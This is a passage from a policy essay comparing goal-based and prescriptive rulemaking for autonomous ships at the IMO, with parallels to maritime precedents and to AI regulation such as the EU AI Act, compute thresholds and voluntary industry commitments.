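When a smoke detector goes off in the engine room of a conventional container ship, someone can go and look. On a ship with no crew, the designer needs a way to confirm the fire that is independent of the smoke detector, such as a heat-sensing camera. The system then has to locate the fire so that the operator ashore can choose the right extinguisher.

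The code does not specify how long the operator has to acknowledge the alarm before the second one sounds. The two-minute limit in SOLAS may still be a useful starting point, since the ship must also comply with all relevant SOLAS fire rules. But that limit suited a crew a few decks away. An operator watching several ships might need longer, while a fire that nobody can fight by hand might require a faster response. Flag states could settle on different limits.

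The code is also less open than the term "goal-based" suggests. A ship can meet a functional requirement by satisfying all of its expected performances, or by following existing IMO rules for parts of the design and satisfying the relevant expected performances for the rest. Neither route covers a design that meets the requirement in another way. For example, a single sensor that was more reliable than two independent ones would still fail the test of independence. However, a flag state can agree to a different approval process, and the whole code is voluntary.

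The chapters on connectivity, anchoring and mooring, and machinery have the opposite problem, because they contain no expected performances. Their functional requirements are fairly detailed in places, but a surveyor has to look elsewhere to find out what counts as adequate.

Setting goals in one instrument does not change prescriptive wording in others. The collision regulations require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". The code instead calls for "adequate situational awareness", with continuous monitoring and prediction of what will happen next, which cameras, radar and software could provide. But it also requires the ship to comply with the collision regulations, so someone still has to decide whether detecting sound with a microphone counts as "hearing" under those regulations.

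### Sixteen years of tankers and bulk carriers

The IMO has tested goal-based standards longest on the hulls of oil tankers and bulk carriers. In May 2010 it adopted a SOLAS regulation that made such standards mandatory for their construction, according to Marine Link's *Bulk Carriers, Oil Tankships* (2014). For example, the ships must be designed to last at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions. The IMO leaves the thickness of the steel to the classification societies and checks whether their rules would achieve the result. DNV, one of these societies, calls the standards the IMO's "rules for class rules".

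The new system took just over six years to go from adoption to first application, and tacit acceptance accounted for less than two of those years. The regulation entered into force in January 2012, but it covers only ships of 150 metres or more whose building contracts date from July 2016 or later, as Marine Link reported. The societies had until the end of 2013 to submit their rules, which auditors then had to examine. The committee accepted the rules of 12 societies in May 2016, Ship Technology reported, only weeks before the regulation began to apply.

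The auditors have since returned to check changes to the rules. Their first maintenance audit, in 2018, covered the 12 societies and their international association, IACS, and found non-conformities (failures to meet the standards) as well as less serious "observations", according to IACS's *Corrective/improvement action plans submitted in response to the findings identified* (2022).

The fourth audit, carried out in 2025, covered rule changes from 2022 to 2024. In May 2026 the committee confirmed that all 14 societies now in the scheme, and the structural rules IACS members share, still complied. Confirmation of a rule changed in early 2022 therefore took more than four years, though this probably didn't stop shipyards from using the rule in the meantime. Checking afterwards lets societies update their detailed rules without waiting for an audit, but a mistake could be built into many ships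 before an auditor finds it.

The audits have found faults. IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee* (2024) describes a combined audit that year, which included new applicants. One society, Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia, had ten non-conformities in its first audit. Auditors concluded in 2025 that it had corrected all ten, though they added two observations, and the maintenance audit found one further non-conformity. At MSC 111 a delegation questioned one of the corrections because it suspected that the society's rules still drew on a newer set of standard wave data without a documented study of the consequences. According to IMO, the committee accepted the corrections but asked the auditors to explain that one. The disagreement was about which wave data to use in the calculation, not about the goal of a safe hull.

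An older finding raises more doubt about whether the detailed rules achieve the goals. In 2015 auditors found no evidence that IACS had compared the reference values in its rules with experiments or with data from ships in service. IACS replied that its rules came from operating experience, but it could not show that it had a systematic procedure for collecting such data. IACS (2025) reported no change since its previous update, and the finding was still open in February 2026, when IACS (2026) reported that a project team was working on the comparison. For a decade, the committee could confirm that the rules met the standards while this check on the calculations remained unfinished.

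### What the auditors spend their time on

Auditors spend much of their effort finding the relevant text. IACS and the IMO Secretariat's *Outcome of GBS workshop* (2021) records a meeting at which auditors complained of submissions that ran to several thousand pages. They often had to read technical documents, a society's rules, old audit reports and past committee decisions to deal with a single finding. Some societies marked their changes in the full rulebook, some listed them in tables, and others sent only the changed provisions. The committee was also short of time. It did not finish the subject at MSC 102, did not reach it at MSC 103 and postponed it to MSC 104.

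Some audit teams also did not know about observations that earlier teams had made, according to a passage quoted in IACS's *Comments on document MSC 102/7/4* (2022). Auditors and societies had no common test for when a finding was closed. IACS considered a finding closed if the society had reported a correction and the next audit did not comment on it.

At the workshop, IACS also said that the functional requirements were worded too loosely and that people understood them differently. For example, programs from different societies could produce different dimensions for the same structural part, even when they applied the shared rules. Everyone agreed that this was not a breach as long as the results met the standards. They also agreed that clearer requirements could remove the grey area, and that only the committee and its working group could write them. Experts still disagree over requirements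 for steel hulls, which engineers have studied for more than a century, so words such as "explainable" in the code for autonomous ships will cause more trouble.

The latest dispute is about how far the audits should reach. The audit team asked whether societies apply the audited rules effectively and how they check their software. IACS replied in *Comments on document MSC 111/4/2* (2026) that both matters lie outside the audits, because flag states already oversee the societies and the IMO audits flag states. That is a fair reading of the present guidelines, but it means the audits can establish that a rulebook is sound, not that a given ship follows it. MSC 111 agreed to set up a working group on the audit process again in December 2026.

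This record supports using goal-based rules to hold private standard-setters to a common public aim. It doesn't show that the ships became safer, and it may make the method look better than it is, because the societies already had detailed hull rules to fill the fourth tier when the goals arrived. That tier is mostly empty for autonomous ships, and the voluntary code doesn't provide for IMO auditors to compare one flag state's judgements with another's.

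### The case for each side

The case for stating goals is strongest where a rule prescribes a way of working that technology has replaced. Requiring alarm buttons in corridors makes sense on a crewed ship but is nearly pointless on one with nobody aboard. A requirement to detect, confirm and locate a fire suits both, and it would not have to be amended to allow a new kind of detector. Avoiding even one amendment is valuable, because one that just misses a SOLAS date can wait almost 66 months.

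Supporters of prescription can answer that SOLAS already allows alternatives through its equivalence clauses, and that the approval process for autonomous ships follows the IMO's guidelines for using them. Prescriptive rules therefore need not forbid new designs, but somebody has to justify each design as an exception. That is tolerable for the first ten autonomous ships, but it would become absurd if most new ships needed the same exception.

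Prescriptive rules make inspection easier. Port inspectors can measure the distance to an alarm button in a minute, but they cannot repeat a risk assessment that took the flag state a year, so they will usually have to trust the certificate. Prescription also treats competitors alike. If one flag state accepts a cheap fire-detection system and another insists on an expensive one, owners have a reason to move their ships to the first. *Proposal for a new output to review guidance* (2022), by two large flag states (the Bahamas and Panama), the cruise lines' association CLIA and others, gives a "level playing field" as a reason to review the guidance attached to some of SOLAS's own goal-based rules.

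Vague goals hurt small flag states most. A government with two surveyors can apply a numerical limit, but it can hardly judge whether navigation software is robust. It will probably delegate that decision to a classification society, which has the expertise and so ends up controlling the means that the rule was supposed to leave to designers.

Goals can also postpone the hard part of rulemaking, which is agreeing on how to comply. Since 2010, SOLAS has required large passenger ships to be able to return to port under their own power after a fire or flood of limited extent. To apply this, designers and surveyors need to know which systems must keep working and how to prove it. DNV reports that the notes explaining this remained "interim" until MSC 111 approved a full revision in 2026. The new notes apply to ships ordered from January 2028, nearly eighteen years after the concept entered SOLAS.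 The rule was binding in the meantime, and shipyards built to it.

### The EU AI Act's missing standards

The European Union faced the same problem with its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, resemble the IMO's functional requirements. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figure. Other articles require risk management, record-keeping and effective human oversight.

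The detail is supposed to come from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's official journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that date.

The high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, largely because the standards, which correspond to the fourth tier, were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the requirements by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under other safety laws by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

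In principle, developers could have complied without standards. The Act lets them show in other ways that a system meets the requirements, and the Commission may write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards aren't available. But a company would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and a regulator might later have disagreed. Large developers can more easily afford the lawyers and engineers to manage that risk than small ones.

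The goals did not cause all of the delay. If legislators had tried to agree on accuracy figures in the Act itself for hiring software, exam marking and border control, they might still be negotiating, and some of the figures would be out of date. By stating goals instead, they settled the general duties early. They had hoped to leave the rest to engineers, but had to reopen the law within two years to change its dates.

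### How a compute threshold ages

The same Act contains a prescriptive rule that was ready on time. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then has extra duties, which it can meet by following a code of practice. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate how many operations it will use before training begins, without having to interpret a word like "appropriate".

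But developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need roughly 7 × 10^24 in 18 months (10^26 / 6^1.5).

| Months after lawmakers set the threshold | Operations needed for the same capability |
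|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 12 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 18 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 24 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 48 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

At this rate, a model that once just reached California's threshold would fall below the EU's, which is ten times lower, after about 15 months. SOLAS amendments can enter into force no sooner than 18 months after adoption. A compute threshold in a treaty with that procedure would be nearly 15 times too high on the earliest day it could take effect, and about 1,300 times too high after one four-year cycle. The growth rate is an estimate and could change, but even a threefold annual gain would make the threshold five times too high after 18 months.

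It also now looks doubtful that thresholds will catch the leading models, although a defender could argue that leading developers will keep using more computing power. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how much computing a model used, which removes part of the usual advantage of a prescriptive rule.

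Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests it may be a better guide to which companies a regulator should watch than to which individual models are dangerous.

A regulator could also revise the threshold, but would first have to know its purpose, which the number alone doesn't show. A threshold meant to cover every model that can do a certain kind of harm should fall about sixfold a year, and would soon apply to small companies and university laboratories. One meant to cover only the few most advanced models might need to stay the same or rise.

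The AI Act partly provides for this. It ties the threshold to a stated concern, models with "high-impact capabilities", and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on other evidence. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' Council objects, normally within three months. This resembles tacit acceptance, with a much shorter wait. California's law requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, though only the legislature can change them.

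### When to combine the two

Combining goals with prescribed means works better than using either alone when the technology changes faster than lawmakers can amend the law and many of the people applying the rules can't judge each case for themselves. The treaty can state the goal and the functional requirement, and a technical body can issue figures that it can revise within months. For the fire alarm, the binding code could require a second alarm if nobody responds, and guidelines could keep two minutes as the default time limit. A small flag state would apply the default, while an owner with a better system could ask for a different figure and supply the evidence.

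The figures have to exist when the goal becomes binding, even if they are crude, to avoid the problem seen with the AI Act. Someone also has to compare them with results, which IACS still had not finished doing after eleven years. States also give up some control when the figures move out of the treaty. The IMO does not let its committees create binding requirements through interpretations, so a default in guidelines would remain a recommendation unless states agreed in advance to be bound by its revisions, and some would probably refuse.

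For equipment that hardly changes, such as guard rails, prescriptive rules are cheaper and there is little reason to give them up. Goals alone make sense for a few novel ships under an expert flag state, which is roughly the position of autonomous shipping in 2026. They would be a poor basis for a code that binds every flag state in 2032, so a set of tested numerical requirements is the most useful thing the committee could get from the years before then.

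## What governs the technology until binding rules arrive?

Autonomous ships are already at sea, but the first binding rules written for them are not due until 2032. Before the voluntary code took effect in July 2026, owners relied on "experimental approvals and individual flag-state arrangements" (gCaptain, 2026). An owner had to satisfy the IMO's guidelines for trials, the exemption clauses in SOLAS, the conditions of any coastal state on the route, a classification society's rules and national law.

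### Trials and exemptions

The IMO approved guidelines for trials of autonomous ships in June 2019, while it was still reviewing its treaties. Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law's *IMO Guidelines on MASS Trials* describes them as the organization's first instrument specifically on autonomous ships. Under the IMO's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials*, the flag state authorizes a ship to take part, and the organizers should also get permission from the coastal or port state "where necessary". A trial should be at least as safe as the existing rules would make it. According to an IMO news release printed by Professional Mariner, the organizers should identify the risks and reduce them as far as reasonably practicable.

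The guidelines don't override SOLAS, so a ship that departs from one of its rules needs a legal basis. Chapter I offers two. Regulation 5 is the equivalence clause. Regulation 4 lets a flag state exempt a ship with "features of a novel kind" from rules on construction, fire protection, life-saving and radio that would seriously impede research. The states the ship will visit must accept its safety arrangements. The chapter on navigation has a separate clause, meant mainly for voyages that are short, sheltered or close to shore, which may help explain why so many early autonomous ships work on coastal routes.

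Flag states must report these exemptions and equivalents to the IMO, which circulates the details to other governments. For equivalents, they must also report on any trials. The IMO has therefore had a way to collect experience since long before autonomous ships. But the reports mainly cover what a government allowed and why, and the clauses don't require governments to report how the ship performed in later years.

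The coastal state's permission matters even for a small voyage. In May 2019 the Maxlimer, a 12-metre uncrewed British boat, carried a box of oysters from Essex to Ostend under remote control, which required cooperation between authorities in both countries. Two neighbouring governments can agree on standing conditions for such crossings so that owners don't have to negotiate each one, but their agreement wouldn't bind a third state further along the coast.

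Classification societies supplied much of the engineering detail. Lloyd's Register published a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017, and DNV followed with a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2018. These documents gave designers guidance to build to, but each society wrote its own. IACS (2026) still considers the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships. It is now writing common recommendations on risk assessment and communications.

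The voluntary code has not replaced the trial guidelines. According to IMO, the working group considered a proposal in 2025 to review the guidelines once the code was in place, but decided that this was outside its remit. MSC 111 approved no revision, but it did settle a doubt about who issues provisional certificates for trials. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* (2026) reports the committee's conclusion that the question would arise only for a ship without a flag, and that unregistered ships should not conduct trials.

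### Norway, Japan and the United Kingdom

Norway approves autonomous ships case by case. In 2020 the Norwegian Maritime Authority issued a circular, RSV 12-2020, telling owners of unmanned or partly unmanned ships what to submit, including a concept of operations, an early hazard analysis and evidence that the design is as safe as a conventional one. An owner can then ask to reduce the crew in stages. The best-known ship in this process is the Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship. In 2017 its owner, the fertilizer company Yara, planned to have it sailing autonomously by 2020, but it began commercial service in 2022 with a crew aboard, on a short coastal route to the port of Brevik.

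Japan has combined government inspection with a large trial programme, MEGURI 2040, which the Nippon Foundation funds. The transport ministry issued safety guidelines in 2022 for designing, installing and operating autonomous systems. In December 2025 the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto passed the ministry's inspection as an autonomous ship and began commercial service in the Inland Sea. Its crew stays aboard and can take over. The ferry belongs to the programme's second stage, which uses four ships and two remote operations centres to prepare for commercial use.

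The United Kingdom began with individual permissions, such as the one for the Maxlimer, and then wrote rules for small craft. The third edition of its Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, has an annex for remotely operated unmanned vessels under 24 metres. An owner can now apply for a certificate against a published standard instead of negotiating each exemption. In *Global cooperation brings breakthrough on first international maritime autonomous surface ships*, the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency also asks industry to contribute to the international work.

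The IMO could easily miss the experience gained under these regimes. The international code does not cover the Japanese ferry, because it carries passengers, or most British workboats, because they are too small. Governments may still apply the code to the workboats and report the results, but they are not required to.

### The experience-building phase

The voluntary code's main purpose, besides guiding flag states in the meantime, is to produce evidence for the binding code. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), governments are meant to submit data on how they apply the code, which the IMO will then analyse to identify where the code needs amendments or additions.

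A chart in the annexes to IMO's report on MSC 111 divides the work into three streams. One collects data and another analyses them, leading to four summary reports and then a comprehensive one. The third drafts the binding code and a new SOLAS chapter XVI to make it mandatory. The chart also includes an assessment of whether the binding code is mature enough, when the committee may revise the date for entry into force.

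Several proposals for the design of the phase are waiting for MSC 112:

- South Korea wants three stages, as in the experience-building phase for ballast water.
- Japan proposes a standard form with three categories of feedback.
- One Sea, an association of companies that develop autonomous shipping, wants standardized data, a record of what keeps owners from using the technology, and strict deadlines.

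Other delegations at MSC 111 asked that reporting not be too burdensome, especially for developing countries. Their concern is reasonable because a long form might get answers only from a few rich flag states, but a short one could leave out what the drafters need. *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)* (Shahbakhsh, 2026) recommends recording where the ship was, which mode it was in and for how long, where the master and operators were, who had control, and whether conditions were normal. It also recommends collecting accounts of near misses and failed transfers of control, with room for operators to explain what confused them.

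For the two-minute fire alarm, drafters choosing a default time for an operator ashore would need response times from many watches, including slow ones, and the number of ships each operator was supervising. A report that the operator "responded successfully" would not help. They would need similar detail about handovers between ship and shore, which may work perfectly in open water and badly in a crowded channel.

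The shipowner or the company running the remote operations centre will usually hold such data. The committee has invited states and international organizations to share their experience, but this doesn't oblige companies to give their governments anything. A flag state could make reporting a condition of the ship's certificate. That would probably improve the evidence more than any change to the form, although owners might then choose a flag state that requires less reporting.

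### Will the evidence arrive in time?

In late 2022 the IMO expected the code to become mandatory "upon experience with its application", according to Marina Civil's *IMO MSC 106 Outcome*. The drafters still plan to use the results of the experience-building phase, but DNV notes that the committee can adopt the binding code before the phase ends. One view at MSC 111 was that the phase should not continue after adoption, in which case a fixed adoption date could cut it short.

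This arrangement has a reasonable defence. If adoption depended on completing the phase, any government that disliked the code could keep asking for more data. Regulators also rarely have all the evidence they want, and states can amend a binding code later. But under the four-year SOLAS cycle, correcting a mistake could take years, and by then owners would have built ships to the mistaken rule.

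If MSC 112 agrees on a reporting form, governments will have about a year to use it before drafting begins. Cargo ships ordered after the code took effect will often still be out of service by then, so the early data will come mostly from ships that governments approved under their older national regimes. Those data can show how autonomous navigation works at sea, but not whether different flag states make similar decisions under the code's approval process.

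The maturity assessment is the best safeguard in the road map, but the chart gives no criteria for it. MSC 112 could set some before anyone knows the results, such as a minimum number of flag states reporting or of real failures examined. Otherwise the committee will have to judge the evidence without criteria in about 2030, when the pressure to meet its own deadline will be greatest.

### How polar guidelines became a code

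Polar shipping went through a longer voluntary stage with much less planning. In the 1990s governments worked on a draft code for polar waters but settled for guidelines, which the IMO issued in 2002 for ice-covered Arctic waters only. In 2007 the cruise ship Explorer hit ice and sank near Antarctica, and everyone aboard survived. In December 2009 the IMO Assembly adopted new guidelines that covered both polar regions, and work on a binding code began at about the same time. The MSC adopted the safety part of the Polar Code in 2014, the MEPC adopted the environmental part in 2015, and both took effect on 1 January 2017.

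The drafters could draw on the guidelines, which already recommended an operating manual and an experienced ice navigator. The code made the manual compulsory and replaced the ice navigator with training requirements for masters and officers. It also introduced a Polar Ship Certificate that records the ship's limits, much as the new certificate for autonomous ships does. Survival equipment must last for the expected time until rescue, which the code sets at no less than five days.

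The IMO had no formal programme for collecting experience before it adopted those requirements. The five-day rule set a sensible goal, but without such a programme, nobody had checked whether standard equipment would achieve it. In April 2016, after the rule was adopted but before it took effect, Norwegian researchers and the coast guard put volunteers into a lifeboat and a life raft off Svalbard in an exercise called SARex. They concluded that people were unlikely to survive five days with standard equipment. The IMO issued interim guidelines on polar survival equipment in 2019, two years after the rule became binding.

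Ships that the code left out waited even longer. Fishing vessels of 24 metres or more, larger yachts and small cargo ships came under some of its navigation rules only in January 2026. That is a discouraging precedent for autonomous passenger ships, which are also waiting for their rules.

### What ballast water changed

Ships take on ballast water to stay stable and can carry foreign species in it from one coast to another. The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 requires them to treat the water before discharging it. For example, each cubic metre discharged must contain fewer than ten viable organisms that are at least 50 micrometres across. The convention needed ratification by 30 states with 35% of the world's tonnage, so it did not enter into force until September 2017.

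The rules changed considerably in the interim. The IMO issued guidelines for testing and approving treatment systems in 2005 and revised them in 2008. Shipowners complained that some approved systems did not work reliably in ordinary service, and another revision in 2016 made the tests more demanding. In 2018 the MEPC turned the guidelines into a mandatory code, which applies to systems installed since October 2020. The original deadlines for existing ships had passed before the convention was in force, and in July 2017 the MEPC agreed to new ones, ending in September 2024. BIMCO later feared that the Net-Zero Framework's deadlines would also pass before it was in force.

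Owners who had bought early systems in good faith could generally keep them. Without that promise, few would have installed anything before they had to. But the promise also meant that equipment that had passed weaker tests stayed in service.

The convention's experience-building phase began when the convention entered into force. A 2017 resolution divided the phase into stages for gathering data, analysing them and reviewing the convention. The resolution also asked port states not to penalize a ship solely for exceeding the discharge limit if it had an approved system and used it properly. This protected owners from punishment for results the IMO wanted to learn about. A similar promise would be useful for autonomous ships, since an owner who reports a failed handover may otherwise risk losing the ship's certificate.

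The MEPC received the analysis in 2022 and approved a plan for revising the convention in 2023, nearly six years after the phase began. Early results included clearer record books, from February 2025, and rules for electronic record books later that year. These changes are useful but modest, given that the phase could draw on thousands of ships. For autonomous ships, the IMO has about three and a half years between agreeing on a framework and adopting the finished code, and far fewer ships to learn from.

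| | Polar shipping | Ballast water | Autonomous ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim rules | Guidelines of 2002 and 2009 | Approval guidelines of 2005, 2008 and 2016 | Trial guidelines of 2019, voluntary code of 2026 |
| Binding from | January 2017 | September 2017 | January 2032 at the earliest |
| Formal collection of experience | None before the code | After entry into force | Before and during drafting |
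| Main effect of experience | Guidelines became compulsory, with new certificates and training | Stricter equipment tests and later deadlines | Not yet known |

The plan for autonomous ships is better than either precedent in one respect, because it puts gathering evidence before the binding text. Shahbakhsh expects this phase to be more complex than the ballast water phase, since it involves crews, remote operators, ports, pilots and software suppliers. A ballast water treatment system can also be judged largely by sampling the water it discharges, but no comparable sample shows whether a remote master is in control.

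### What can go wrong in the meantime

Ballast water also shows how national rules can diverge. The United States never joined the convention, and in 2012 it set its own approval requirements for treatment systems. A system approved under the IMO guidelines needed separate US approval for permanent use in US waters, and the Coast Guard granted the first such approval only in December 2016. For years, owners trading worldwide had to buy equipment without knowing whether it would meet both sets of rules.

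Autonomous ships could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Infomarine reports that the certificate forms in the voluntary code are only examples, so each state has to create its own. In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the institute's group on autonomous ships, warns that the sector could fragment if every operator, supplier, classification society and regulator interprets the code separately. He suggests a common method for recording what evidence satisfies each requirement and who accepts it. Some divergence is useful while nobody knows which approach is best, as long as governments report their results in a comparable form.

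Early designs can also shape the rules they will have to meet. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a study of a very large ore carrier whose bridge could be empty on the open ocean in low-risk conditions. The partners are the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its autonomous navigation company Avikus and the classification society ABS. They plan to measure how quickly the crew responds and use the results to decide when the bridge can be left unattended. Avikus expects this to be the first kind of autonomous ship to reach the market under the IMO's code.

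If it is, much of the early evidence will concern ships with a rested crew a few decks from the bridge. Limits that suit those ships could become the default for ships with nobody aboard, where a slow response is far more dangerous. The study is a good sign, because the partners intend to publish the result and ABS will review the concept independently, but the drafters also need evidence from other designs.

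Regulators that copy others worry too little about weak reporting, because successful trials are easy to collect. Shahbakhsh thinks the greater danger is false confidence from evidence gathered mainly in narrow, promotional trials under controlled conditions. Companies have reason to publicize a smooth crossing and keep a confused handover of control private. This is probably the most serious of the four risks for autonomous ships, because the binding code could then repeat the voluntary one with "should" changed to "shall".

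Interim rules can also reduce the pressure for binding ones. In 2017, the IMO approved interim guidelines on the fire safety of fibre-reinforced plastic in ships. They were still interim when it revised them in 2026 to reflect experience. That may be fine for a specialized material that few ships use. During MSC 111's debate on new fuels, one view was that the effectiveness of voluntary guidelines would "depend entirely on the rigour" with which governments applied them.

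This seems less likely with autonomous ships. The IMO wrote the voluntary code to "facilitate future transition to mandatory status" and has published a date for that transition, and the classification societies want clear requirements. The IMO had set no such date when it issued the polar guidelines in 2002, and binding rules took another fourteen years.

### The EU code of practice for AI

AI already has interim regimes of its own. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

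Under the safety chapter, the Commission's AI Office collects more information than the IMO does so far. Developers have to give the office a safety framework and a report on each model's risks and the measures against them. They also have to report serious incidents by set deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

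Developers assess their own models first, and the code also calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. The AI Office then checks the documents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties in the AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An IMO committee has no comparable power over a shipowner.

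The EU's duties for AI developers are already law, so a developer that doesn't sign the code of practice must show compliance by other means. The goals are thus binding and the means voluntary, whereas both are voluntary for autonomous ships until 2032. Developers may rely on the code until formal European standards replace it, but those standards have no firm date. The regime's weakness is that most of the evidence stays with one regulator. Developers must publish summaries of their reports only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks, so governments outside the EU may learn little.

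### The White House Accord

The United States has taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

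These deadlines are much shorter than any the IMO has managed, and the companies could meet them without waiting for a legislature. But they are for creating teams, audits and controls. None requires companies to send incident reports to a common repository, so by February 2027 there could be six sets of auditors but still no shared record of incidents for regulators to consult.

The companies also hire the auditors who do the checking. Shipowners likewise pay the classification societies that survey their ships, but those societies answer to flag states, which the IMO audits. An AI auditor without similar supervision would have less protection against pressure from a client that wanted a favourable report.

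The accord's announced dates do not include one for a law. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none had passed by 4 December. The accord could still help bring about legislation, as the polar guidelines did with the Polar Code, if the audits produce findings that lawmakers can compare.

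The order of the deadlines makes that harder, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Some may agree on the scope of an audit before anyone has decided what it should test. The January standards could correct this by requiring every auditor to examine the same core controls and report failures in the same form.

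## When should the rules be written?

Rules can come too late, as may happen with the standards for AI auditors under the White House Accord, or too early, before anyone knows what they need to cover. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, explained why the right moment is hard to find.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to steer early on, when "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify steering it, but that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that later writers cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

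*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the polluted air or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harm is obvious, but the car is hard to change because so much else depends on it. Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment.

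The dilemma is milder for some technologies than for others. Croy points out that the effects of an electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of any car in 1908. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined why some technologies are harder to control than others. He found that a new technology is easier to control if it does harm in familiar ways, for instance by emitting a known pollutant. Regulators also cope well when a few competent organizations run the dangerous equipment and can build in several layers of safety, as in civil aviation. They struggle when the harm comes from a previously unknown mechanism or depends on how people choose to use the technology. Parson lists AI among the "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers many different capabilities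 and rules can easily fail to cover the ones they were meant for.

Autonomous ships are a relatively easy case for regulators, because collisions, groundings and fires are old dangers and governments already certify ships before they sail. Two narrower problems are unfamiliar: how people behave when they supervise several ships from a screen, and what happens when one software fault affects a whole fleet.

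### Waiting, precaution and planned revision

Waiting for evidence makes sense when the harm is limited and reversible. The United States roughly followed this approach with car pollution. Parson says millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone started to clean them up, and he counts such cases as successes only if nature can recover.

Precaution means restricting a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. Parson thinks that regulators will need more precaution where waiting could be disastrous, and that some of their early controls will turn out too strict. Regulators should therefore be able to tighten or loosen the controls as they learn. He accepts that this would move some power from elected bodies to technical ones.

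Collingridge had little faith in prediction, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes are quick and cheap to find and correct. This means keeping several options open, moving in small steps and avoiding large fixed costs. The operators of three Norwegian ships are also moving in small steps. They have moved the chief engineer ashore and want approval to move the navigator next and the captain last, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. If one of these steps goes badly, they can put that person back on board, which would not be possible on a ship built without a bridge or cabins.

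Croy objects that staying correctable costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much is worth spending on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew it would be a problem. This is a good objection to Collingridge's general rule, but it is weaker for the Norwegian ships. The main cost of caution there is the wages of the people still aboard, and the owners know exactly how much those are.

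Planned revision is meant to avoid the choice between writing rules early and writing them late. The International Risk Governance Center (IRGC, 2018) describes "planned adaptive regulation" as a rule that includes a plan for its own review and revision. The idea is popular, but agencies often fail to follow it through. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American initiatives to review existing rules. Only five combined a commitment to reconsider a rule with a systematic effort to collect new evidence. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept them.

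The most developed of the five is the review of American air quality standards. Amendments that Congress passed in 1977 require the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind each standard every five years. The agency has often been late, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. But it completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Its early standard for airborne particles covered all suspended particles, but research showed that smaller ones were more strongly linked to illness, so the agency turned to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. Congress had added money for research aimed at the coming reviews.

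The IMO's plan for autonomous ships has both elements that McCray and colleagues looked for, since states are supposed to collect evidence and then use it to write the binding code. But nobody can take the Maritime Safety Committee to court if its review is late or has no substance. The road map also ends when the binding code enters into force, so any later review would depend on states asking for one.

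### What was forecast and what sailed

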